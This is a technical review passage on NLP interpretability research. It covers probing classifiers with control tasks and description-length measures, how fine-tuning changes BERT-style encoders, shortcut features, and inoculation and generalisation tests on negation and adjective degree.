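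Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a recurrent forerunner of BERT, and a standard task with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might always be a preposition and "ran" always an adjective. No grammatical knowledge helps with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is

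selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units also learns 92.8 percent of an arbitrary tag list, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The usual way to restrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

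Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to identify.

If memorising depends on how clearly the vectors identify words, the control has a weakness, because its score reflects the encoder as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested that it learned the least by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come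 only from the probe.

Random-label controls are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, presents them as the baseline for probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a variant that shuffles the labels between sequences. On an artificial task called Parity, probes with the real labels scored at least 99.97 percent, and those with shuffled labels scored between 49.8 and 50.2 percent.

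For the comparative correlative, testing a probe on new adjectives largely serves as a control, because memorising an answer for "louder" and "quieter" does not help the probe with "richer" and "poorer". The tester should also change the sentence template, because the probe could otherwise learn a pattern specific to it.

### Measuring the effort a probe needs

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how hard it was to extract the labels from the encoder's vectors. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by imagining two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives a label the probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so the higher the probability the probe gives the correct label, the fewer bits Alice has to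 send.

Bob also needs the probe. In the version called online coding, Alice never sends it. She sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far. With *K* possible labels and *t*₁ items in the first block, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label | vector, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

The sum runs over the items after the first block. Suppose there are 1,000 true-or-false labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600:

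| Block | Probe A: probability of the right label | Bits | Probe B: probability of the right label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.5 (no training yet) | 100 | 0.5 (no training yet) | 100 |
| Next 300 | 0.8 | 97 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Last 600 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.95 | 44 |
| Total | | 241 | | 444 |

Both probes end up equally good, but A learns the pattern after 100 examples and B needs 400. A's shorter code means the property is easier to extract from A's input vectors.

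Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's vector does not depend on context, a large probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 versus 93.7 percent). The code length was nevertheless shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits versus 302. It was shorter for the real tags with all ten probe designs they tried on that layer, whereas accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly with eight of them.

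The method also separates trained encoders from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

### Readable does not mean used

Even a short code and a selective probe show only that the information can be recovered from the vectors. Because the classifier head was trained for a different task than the probe, a fine-tuned model may accurately encode who paid whom and still answer by counting shared words.

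A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a linear probe misses information that the encoder stores in a more complicated way. A large nonlinear probe may find this information, but it may also compute the answer itself from the words. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The original text also "contains" the answer to every balanced item in this sense.

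For such reasons, *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) proposes measuring how well a representation suits a task rather than whether it contains the answer. By that measure, fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, is sometimes better than BERT.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by removing it from the vectors and seeing whether the answers change. *Refit the Probe* is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", and a feature may survive elsewhere in the vector if researchers remove only the direction that the first probe used. Training a new probe after the removal is a sensible way to check whether the feature is still there.

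### What changes during fine-tuning

#### Better pooling instead of new knowledge

*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, a second 2020 study led by Mosbach, compares pretrained and fine-tuned versions of base-size BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The team fine-tuned the models on four tasks, including grammaticality judgements (CoLA) and film reviews. They then trained 390 linear probes to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a noun or verb had been replaced by another, or two clauses were in the wrong order.

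Fine-tuning on CoLA substantially improved the detection of swapped words when the probe used the opening token's vector. When the probe used the average of all token vectors, the improvement nearly disappeared, and fine-tuning beat the pretrained encoder in only a few cases. The pretrained encoder already held most of the information needed to detect swaps, spread across the sentence's token vectors, and fine-tuning gathered it in the vector that the classifier head uses.

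The attention patterns support this. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to another token's new vector. The team measured how widely the opening token spreads its attention, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *a*ⱼ log *a*ⱼ

where *a*ⱼ is the weight on token *j*. The entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one token and highest if every token gets the same share. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on CoLA through the opening token, the entropy rose considerably in the last three layers. It changed little when the team fine-tuned through the average instead.

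Fine-tuning on film reviews lowered probe scores for detecting swapped and replaced words, especially in RoBERTa. The team could not tell whether the encoder had lost this information or still held it in a form that a linear probe could not read. They also mention a result that fits less well with their own. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on grammatical analysis improved the results of a related probe, and attributed this to better linguistic knowledge.

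#### Probes that hardly react

Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on four question-answering datasets. Before and after, they trained edge probes on the encoder's vectors. They also fine-tuned on two of the datasets with random noun phrases as the answers. The figures are F1 scores:

| What the probe identifies | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, four datasets | After training on random answers |
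|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 77.7–80.7 | 74.0–74.8 |
| Phrases that refer to the same thing | 81.2 | 80.2–82.3 | 78.9–79.5 |
| Parts of speech | 96.1 | 94.3–95.8 | 91.7–92.0 |
| Names | 93.0 | 90.9–93.5 | 86.2–86.8 |

Of the 16 scores after normal fine-tuning, 12 are slightly lower than before and three are higher. Yet fine-tuning must have changed the encoder in some important way, because question-answering performance fell by 50 to 70 percent when the researchers froze the encoder and trained only the new layers.

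They then looked at questions that seem to require resolving coreference, such as recognising that "he" refers to the philosopher Leo Strauss. The fine-tuned model answered these much better than the model with a frozen encoder, but the coreference probe showed no difference between the two encoders. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that edge probes may fail to measure this skill, partly because the probing datasets contain artefacts. Another possible explanation is that the frozen encoder already represented who "he" is, but in a form that the small output layer could not combine with the question. Fine-tuning would then improve the answers without changing the probe's results.

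#### Moving clusters apart

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, examined the arrangement of the vectors directly by grouping them into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more, at least one label is spread over more than one cluster.

On a task with 50 types of question, a tiny BERT with 4.4 million parameters had 399 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after, and the accuracy of a probe rose from 68 to 84 percent. BERT-base went from 162 clusters to 51, and probe accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent. On other tasks, BERT-base had one cluster per label from the start, so the encoder didn't need to change, but fine-tuning still pushed the clusters further apart.

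Fine-tuning for one task can bring together what another task needs to keep apart. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning BERT-base on several tasks and then probing for the function of prepositions, which has 40 labels:

| Fine-tuned on | Average change in distance to the nearest other label | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.8 |
| Functions of prepositions | +5.29 | 89.6 |
| Roles of prepositions, a related task | +1.02 | 88.5 |
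| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.2 |

Part-of-speech tagging treats all prepositions alike, and training on it moved all 40 labels closer to their neighbours. Similarly, a classifier that follows the overlap rule treats items A and B alike, and training may move their vectors closer together. A probe that fails on the fine-tuned encoder therefore does not show that the pretrained one lacked the information.

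Despite these changes, fine-tuning partly preserved the overall arrangement of the labels. Even in BERT-base's upper layers, the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5. Zhou and Srikumar left out BERT-large because its fine-tuning runs varied too much to compare, so their findings cover only smaller models.

#### Less fine-tuned vectors

If fine-tuning discards differences that its task does not need, a heavily fine-tuned encoder should be a worse starting point for unrelated tasks. Sancheti, Dale and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Less Mature is More Adaptable for Sentence-level Language Modeling*. They froze several BERT-based encoders, computed one vector per sentence, and trained a new network on these vectors. The tasks included putting shuffled sentences back in order and inference from premises of several sentences.

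Plain BERT, with its token vectors averaged, did better than versions fine-tuned extensively to produce good sentence vectors. On scientific texts, even the average from BERT's first layer beat SBERT, one of the fine-tuned versions. Scores on MTEB, a popular benchmark for text vectors, predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation was at most 0.22 across the four combinations of task and domain, and −0.53 for ordering scientific sentences. These correlations come from only a few encoders, so the exact values mean little.

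Further training can, however, add information that a vector could not have contained before. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) probed Llama decoders with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. A decoder processes text from left to right, so the vector of a sentence's first word cannot reflect the words after it, and probes had great difficulty predicting from an early word whether a later noun was animate. After additional training that let the model use context from both directions, the probes did this much better but became worse at recovering information about earlier words. Another round of training, which makes the vectors of matching texts more similar and those of other texts less similar, largely reversed this loss. Such training changes how a model processes text, so it goes well beyond ordinary fine-tuning of an encoder.

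### Which feature the classifier ends up using

Lovering and colleagues tried to predict when a fine-tuned model will rely on the intended feature and when it will rely on a shortcut. They hypothesized that the model tends to use features that are easy to extract, but stops relying on an easy but unreliable feature if the training data contain enough evidence against it.

They tested it first with sequences of numbers and a small recurrent network without pretraining. Suppose the label is 1 if the first and last numbers are the same, but most sequences with label 1 also contain a 2:

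| Sequence | First and last the same? | Contains a 2? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 2 5 7 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 3 9 4 6 | No | No | 0 |
| 8 2 1 5 | No | Yes | 0 |

The first two sequences fit both rules, and only the third shows that looking for a 2 is the wrong rule. If one training example in a thousand is of the third kind, the shortcut is right on 99.9 percent of the training examples. On a test with equal numbers of the first and third kinds, a model using the shortcut always outputs 1 and scores 50 percent.

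Which rule the network learns depends on how easily it can detect each feature. The researchers measured this by description length, but they let the whole network train instead of freezing it. Detecting a 2 took 0.37 kilobits, and detecting equal first and last numbers took 398. The ratio of the two,

relative extractability = *L*(shortcut feature) / *L*(intended feature)

was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned the right rule with only 0.1 percent of such examples.

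To test pretrained models, Lovering's team built 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, a verb has to agree with its subject, and the shortcut is to look at the nearest noun. Each dataset had 2,000 training examples, and the team varied the share that contradicted the shortcut from zero to half to find the smallest share at which the model was almost perfect. Models needed a smaller share when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.67 for T5. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it even if no training examples contradicted the shortcut.

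BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature when there was no competing shortcut, but an easier feature could keep them from using it. The researchers infer that fine-tuning may not uncover a feature that is too hard to extract after pretraining. They note that they measured a correlation and did not show that making a feature easier to extract causes the model to use it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to training by reward.

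The same reasoning fits BERT-base's trouble with word overlap. Shared words are easy to detect, and only about 0.07 percent of MNLI's training examples contradict the strict overlap rule. That is below 0.1 percent, the lowest nonzero rate that Lovering and colleagues tried. The comparison is rough, since 0.1 percent of their 2,000 examples is only two sentences, whereas MNLI has hundreds of counterexamples.

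### How much pretraining it takes

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked when an encoder starts to prefer linguistic features over superficial ones. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, whose training text they estimate at 30 billion words.

Each of their 20 tasks combines a linguistic feature with a surface feature. For example, in every training sentence with label 1, the main verb ends in "-ing" and the sentence contains "the", while neither is true of the sentences with label 0. The test sentences have one feature without the other, so the model's answers show which feature it relies on. The score is a correlation that runs from −1 for a model that always follows the surface feature to 1 for one that always follows the linguistic feature. If a model makes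 equally many errors on both labels, its score is twice its accuracy minus one.

Before comparing preferences, the team checked whether each model could learn each feature on its own. Most could, even with little pretraining, although two of the four linguistic features required about 100 million words of pretraining data. The preference for linguistic features took much more pretraining to appear. When the fine-tuning data contained no counterexamples to the surface rule, only RoBERTa-base favoured the linguistic rule with some regularity, and it still often used the surface one.

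The team then replaced a small part of the training data with sentences that contradict the surface rule:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached with 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly wins with none |

In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining text, because some of the smaller models also had fewer parameters and RoBERTa-base came from a different training run. Among the surface features, models rarely relied on sentence length but relied heavily on capital letters.

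These linguistic features are much simpler than the meaning of a comparative correlative. While designing the tasks, Warstadt and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to identify sentences containing a pair of antonyms, and only RoBERTa-base could. An encoder that cannot recognise "bigger" and "smaller" as opposites would have trouble with a test built from those words.

### Rival accounts of fine-tuning

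Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning contributes, and three accounts lead to different expectations for a balanced test.

| Account | Probe on the pretrained encoder | Balanced test after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning selects among existing features | Succeeds | Depends on whether the training data favour the right feature; near chance if they favour a shortcut |
| Fine-tuning teaches the task's format | Succeeds | Good, and nearly matched by the pretrained encoder with a better prompt or better pooling |
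| Fine-tuning builds new abilities | Fails | Good only if the training data are extensive and cover the rule; probes then succeed too |

The selection account has the most direct support. It explains why encoders whose vectors contain information about semantic roles can fail to use that information after training on MNLI, and why a few counterexamples can change the rule that a well-pretrained RoBERTa learns. It also explains why fine-tuning runs with the same MNLI score can differ so much on HANS, since several available features fit the training data about equally well.

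The format account fits the results on pooling, where fine-tuning mainly moved information into the opening token's vector. It also fits the corrected DeBERTa's scores on yes/no questions, which were 80.8 percent without fine-tuning and 90.4 percent after it. But format alone cannot explain why a classifier that has learned exactly which labels to give, and scores well on MNLI, still fails on balanced items.

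It is harder to rule out that fine-tuning creates new abilities. The tiny BERT's 16-point gain on question types came with a large reorganisation of its vectors, and training a decoder to read in both directions made new information available at earlier words. Small models with weak pretraining have more left to learn, so fine-tuning may build more in them than in an encoder with a billion parameters. A linear probe that fails before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards does not prove that the ability is new, because fine-tuning may only have made an existing distinction linear. Comparing code lengths for linear and nonlinear probes helps to separate the two cases. If a small nonlinear probe gives a short code on the pretrained encoder, the distinction was there before fine-tuning.

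If an encoder scores near chance on the comparative correlative after training on MNLI, probing its pretrained vectors is the most informative next measurement. If the probe solves both items of most pairs with new adjectives and sentence frames, the encoder holds enough information and the problem lies in what training on MNLI rewarded. If a linear probe and a small nonlinear one both fail at every layer, it becomes more likely that the encoder lacks the knowledge, though the probes may also have had too few examples to find the rule.

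## Training on the test and interpreting a recovery

If a classifier trained on MNLI fails a balanced test, a tester can train it further on a few of the test's items and score it on the rest. This shows whether the whole encoder can learn to give the right answers, unlike a probe, which tests what a small model can read from frozen vectors. The score often rises quickly, but it is hard to tell why. The extra training may have brought out something the encoder learned in pretraining, taught it a new rule, or merely taught it how the test's makers build their items.

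### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a procedure. They start with a model that does well on an original dataset, such as MNLI, and much worse on a challenge dataset. They continue training on a small number of challenge items, stop once accuracy on the original development data has not improved for five passes, and measure both scores again. They distinguish three outcomes:

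| Outcome | Challenge score | Original score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original training data lacked such examples |
| The gap stays | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | This kind of model cannot adapt to the challenge |
| The original score falls | May or may not rise | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because of artefacts in one of them |

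They tried this on altered MNLI items from earlier work. In the word overlap set, every hypothesis ends in "and true is true", and in the negation set it ends in "and false is not true". Neither phrase changes the correct label. ESIM, the recurrent network that also failed on HANS, needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03 percent of the size of MNLI's training data, to close over 90 percent of the gap on both sets. It also kept its MNLI score. But a model can succeed on the negation set just by learning to ignore a fixed phrase, so this recovery shows little about whether it understands negation.

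On misspelled words, training barely helped. On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and a simpler model did so with 750, but their MNLI scores fell substantially. The researchers doubted that anyone could teach a model arithmetic with so few examples, and they found three rules that label 82 percent of the 7,596 items correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" (right for all 1,235 such items).
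2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" (right for 2,532 of 2,664).
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment" (right for 2,466 of 3,697).

None of these rules uses the numbers.

Both models predate BERT-type encoders. With an encoder, pretraining may already have supplied the knowledge, and the classifier may not have learned to use it because MNLI did not require it. The three outcomes do not cover this possibility.

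### Eight tests of how adjectives express degree

*Adjective Scale Probe* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2023) applies the idea to encoders and to a subject close to the comparative correlative. It has eight tests:

| Test | What a model has to know |
|---|---|
| Degree ordering | A gigantic rod is big, but a big rod need not be gigantic |
| Dimension mismatch | An excellent rod need not be big |
| Argument mismatch | If the rod is big, the pole need not be |
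| Booster | A big rod need not be very big |
| Diminisher | "Relatively big" is weaker than "big" |
| Negation | A rod that is not small need not be big |
| Comparative | A rod that is bigger than another need not be big |
| Superlative | What "the biggest" implies depends on what is being compared |

Each test comes in two forms. One asks whether a sentence follows from another, as in the table, and the other uses numbers. Given that a 120 cm rod is long and an 80 cm rod is short, the model judges 40 other statements, one for each length from 60 to 138 cm in steps of 2 cm. People accept every length above 120 cm as long and become more willing to say "long" as the length rises from 100 to 120 cm.

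Liu, Xiang and Ding tested BERT and DeBERTa-v3, each in two sizes and fine-tuned on MNLI. They also tested two versions of T0, a larger model not trained on inference. On most tests the models scored below the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more frequent label. In the sentence form, the best model on each test beat this baseline by at most ten percent. All the models tended to conclude that a big rod is gigantic, and that it is very big. In the number form, most of them accepted little besides the exact number in the premise.

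The team then fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa on 6,000 items from the first three tests and none from the other five. They repeated this four times. Each time, they left half of the adjectives out of the sentence-form training items and one of four scales (length, mass, price and temperature) out of the number-form items. No training statement used a number between 80 and 120.

In the sentence form, the models now scored about 100 percent on degree ordering with new adjectives. The training items don't show which of two new adjectives is stronger, so that information must come from pretraining. It could be word frequency rather than meaning, because strong adjectives like "gigantic" tend to be rarer than weak ones like "big". But the models still failed the five tests left out of training. They had learned that "gigantic" implies "big" but not how "very" changes an adjective.

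The number form gave better transfer. DeBERTa became gradually more likely to answer "long" between 80 and 120, although it had seen no examples in that range, and the large version also came close to human answers on boosters, diminishers and negation. BERT transferred less well. The researchers ran control experiments to rule out superficial rules, and they conclude that DeBERTa may have learned during pretraining how adjectives express degree but needs specific training to apply it. Their conclusion fits the results for the number form and the new adjectives, but the failures on the untrained sentence tests suggest that what the models learned was tied closely to the format.

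### New words

A recovery leaves open whether the model learned the rule or just the test's templates, and how much of what it uses came from pretraining. To find out whether it learned the rule, the tester has to hold something back from training, and the result depends on what is held back.

Using new names in the test items is the weakest way to separate them from the training items. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, generated items about logic and comparison, such as who is taller than whom, and used different names for training and testing. With 3,000 training items per topic, BERT mastered the logic items and kept its benchmark scores. But the training and test items shared the same templates, and on the comparative correlative, swapping the names hardly changed any encoder's answers even without training.

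*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) tests models on sentence pairs in which one noun is replaced with a more general or more specific one. "The children are holding flowers" entails that they are holding plants. Negation reverses the direction, so "The children are not holding plants" entails that they are not holding flowers. BERT-base, trained on SNLI, scored 94.4 percent on the items without negation and 2.2 percent on the negated ones. Its predictions evidently reflected how the nouns were related but not the negation. After training on negated items whose nouns did not appear in the test, it scored 90.0 percent on the negated test items, and its SNLI score fell only from 90.8 to 90.5 percent.

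This is a much stronger result than recognising a fixed phrase, but it doesn't quite show that BERT had learned what "not" does. All the new training and test items contained a negation, so a model could succeed without using the word "not", by learning that the sentence with the more specific noun follows from the other. The tester therefore also needs to retest the items without negation. The 200 test items also come from only six groups of nouns, and the group for "dog" supplies 88 of them.

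ScoNe-NLI adds the missing contrast by extending these items to six types with zero, one or two negations, only some of which affect the changed noun. A model that knows the nouns but ignores every negation should get four of the six types right and score about 67 percent. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI, and the models scored 62.8 and 64.4 percent, close to that figure. When trained instead on ScoNe's own 6,012 examples, BERT-large scored between 93.5 and 98.5 percent on the six types and RoBERTa-large between 97.5 and 100. To score this high, a model must distinguish negations that affect the changed noun from those that don't, at least within these six patterns.

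#### Checking how the model gets its answers

Geiger's team also replaced the changed noun's vector at the third layer of their retrained BERT with the corresponding vector from another item. If the model stores the relation between the nouns there and uses it, the answer should reverse when the two items have opposite relations and stay the same otherwise. After about seven million swaps, the largest group for which this always held contained 98 of the 2,678 items. A group of that size is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it covers less than four percent of the data. The team tested only one location exhaustively, so the model may store and use the relation at other locations for other items.

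### New templates and new constructions

*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) replies directly to the inoculation paper. It argues that a closed gap may only mean that the model has adapted to one dataset, and tests this by varying the training and test items separately.

One topic was sentences like "Maria lent Paul the car", which entails "Maria lent the car to Paul". The contradictions omit the thing lent, leaving "Maria lent Paul". A BERT-base classifier trained on MNLI got 99.9 percent of the entailed items right and 2.3 percent of the contradictions, for an overall score of 50.8 percent. After further training on up to 4,000 items, it got about 90 percent of the contradictions right in templates it had never seen, and lost about two points on MNLI. It did well on new verbs but poorly on complicated sentences after training on simple ones. But "Maria lent Paul"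 is odd enough that a classifier might reject it without using the premise, so a hypothesis-only baseline is worth running here too.

They also tested BERT on numbers. When they held back templates but drew numbers from the same range, BERT learned the task after 10,000 examples and was nearly perfect after 100,000. But when they trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70 percent even after 20,000 examples. BERT had apparently memorised which of the particular numbers in training were larger. Testing only on new templates would have missed this and suggested, on the usual reading, that MNLI had simply lacked such examples. A test needs to hold back whatever the rule is supposed to generalise over, which for the comparative correlative is mainly the adjectives.

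The most demanding test is a different construction that depends on the same knowledge. Models that learned PAWS, for instance, did not get much better at telling apart two-word phrases. A recent case comes from search. NevIR is a set of paired documents that differ only in a negation, each with its own query, and a model has to rank the right document first for both queries. Guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. ExcluIR tests queries that exclude something, such as flowers "besides tulips". van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, trained several models on each set and tested them on both:

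| Model | Parameters | How it compares query and document | NevIR before training | NevIR after training | Did training on one set help with the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-mpnet | 110 million | Separately, by their vectors | 11.1 | 50.1 | No |
| MonoT5-base | 223 million | Together | 34.9 | 71.3 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | Together | 46.3 | About the same as MonoT5 | No |

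MonoT5 has a decoder as well as an encoder, so it is not quite the kind of model this report covers. Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute its success to its size and to reading the query and document together, but Mistral is about 30 times larger and also reads them together. Only MonoT5 transfers, so the cause remains unclear. Training on both sets gave the best or nearly the best scores on both.

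The search study also complicates the third outcome. The version of MonoT5 with the best NevIR score did poorly on ordinary searches, scoring 0.16 on a measure that averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result. A version chosen to balance the two goals scored 0.30 on ordinary searches and 71.6 percent on NevIR, no lower than the first version's NevIR score. A drop in the original score can therefore come from training for too long, and a tester should try other stopping points before attributing the drop to a conflict between the datasets.

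### What pretraining contributed

A score on new templates shows what the model can do now, but finding out where the ability came from requires a control without pretraining. When Geiger's team trained a randomly initialised BERT on the negated items, it reached 62.3 percent, compared with 96.7 percent for pretrained BERT. Neither model was trained on SNLI. Most of the success therefore depended on pretraining. The researchers attributed the randomly initialised model's 12 points above chance to artefacts in the data.

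Without such a control, a recovery is easy to misread. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) asked encoders to fill gaps like "A chicken ___ has horns" with one of five words from "never" to "always". Training raised the score of a version of BERT-large from 10 percent to 57 percent. But a small network with only a fixed vector for each word and no pretrained encoder reached 56 percent, so nearly all of BERT-large's final score evidently came from the training data.

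The same team's test of comparing ages gave a different result. They kept each encoder frozen, trained only the prediction head on ages from 43 to 120, and tested it on ages from 15 to 38. As a second control, they deleted everything except the two ages and the gap, and replaced "older" and "younger" with nonsense words. The last column gives the average loss of accuracy from this change, with more weight on small training sets:

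| Model | Without training | Best score after training | Loss without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98 | 100 | 51 |
| BERT-large, trained on whole-word blanks | 70 | 100 | 15 |
| BERT-large | 50 | 57 | 0 |
| Fixed word vectors | 49 | 79 | 0 |

Two encoders reached 100 percent by the end of training, but only RoBERTa-large could do the task from the start, and its accuracy fell to chance when the sentence was removed. The other encoder also did fairly well with bare numbers and nonsense words, so it must have learned part of the task in training. RoBERTa-large's knowledge was also narrow. It scored 76 percent when the sentence gave years of birth, but 12 percent when the wording still referred to birth years but the numbers looked like ages.

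These results make fast improvement alone a doubtful sign of earlier knowledge. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) reports that RoBERTa rose from 59 to 77 percent on questions about word hierarchies after training on 100 examples, and calls this strong evidence of prior competence. A hundred examples cannot teach a model many facts about words, but they can teach it the quirks of a template, especially if those are much easier to extract than the intended feature. The claim therefore requires showing that a model without pretraining fails to improve after training on the same 100 examples.

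#### Shuffled labels and unrelated training

As with probes, the tester can also shuffle the labels among the training items. Accuracy on new items should then stay at fifty percent. If it rises, the procedure itself is creating the improvement. This can happen when the tester picks the best of many settings using the test items. The inoculation paper is open to this objection because Liu and colleagues report the learning rate with the best challenge score.

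Training on an unrelated task serves a similar purpose. Tan and Blanco trained encoders on over 1.6 million examples from Wikipedia to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. With negations such as "uncomfortable", this raised RoBERTa-large's later score on questions about negated passages from 54.1 to 68.0 percent. As a control, they trained it to judge whether two sentences belong together, using text without negations, and its score rose to 63.9 percent. About 70 percent of the gain therefore did not need any training on negation. They write that the control degrades performance, which was true of BERT-large on one test but not of RoBERTa-large here.

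The part that did concern negation also transferred poorly to inference. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the best version of RoBERTa-large scored 21.5 percent on the negated items from Geiger's team, up from 6.0 percent but still far below chance.

### Three learning curves

A learning curve shows the score after training on different numbers of items. Suppose a tester has three encoders, A, B and C, all fine-tuned on MNLI, and trains them on comparative correlative pairs about Anna and Ben. The test uses only new adjectives. Half of its items follow the training templates and half follow unseen ones, in which the rules concern animals and the comparison sometimes runs the other way ("Ben is smaller than Anna"). These accuracies are invented:

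| Encoder | Templates | 0 items | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Seen | 50 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| A | Unseen | 50 | 80 | 89 | 93 |
| B | Seen | 50 | 71 | 94 | 99 |
| B | Unseen | 50 | 51 | 52 | 54 |
| C | Seen | 50 | 52 | 61 | 86 |
| C | Unseen | 50 | 51 | 58 | 81 |

All three encoders start at 50 percent because they answer "entailment" every time. Suppose also that copies of the encoders with random weights never score above 55 percent on unseen templates, and that training on shuffled labels leaves every score near 50 percent.

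Encoder A probably learned most of what the test requires during pretraining but failed to use it after fine-tuning on MNLI. Training on fifty items is enough to correct its tendency to answer "entailment", and almost all of the improvement carries over to new adjectives and templates.

**Encoder B** has learned the templates, since it ends with the best score on seen templates but has gained almost nothing on the others. Its 54 percent on the 400 unseen items has a confidence interval of about 49 to 59, even if all the items are independent. The curve does not prove that B lacks the knowledge, because an easy cue in the templates may have kept it from using anything else. The tester should remove that cue and train again.

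Encoder C seems to learn the rule during fine-tuning. It needs hundreds of training items, but what it learns generalizes. Pretraining still matters, since a copy with random weights fails, but it provided a starting point for learning the rule rather than the finished ability.

Pooling the two kinds of template would hide this. After 200 items, B would average 73 percent and C about 60, so B would look like the better model.

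Curves from real runs are less tidy. With 16 examples per step, 20 passes over 50 items come to only 80 steps, so a flat start may mean that the run failed. The precautions against failed runs therefore matter at every point, and the tester should also repeat each point with different random selections of items. Plotting pair accuracy and the MNLI score at every point also helps. If pair accuracy stays near zero while the training loss falls, the model has memorised the training items and still gives both members of each new pair the same answer.
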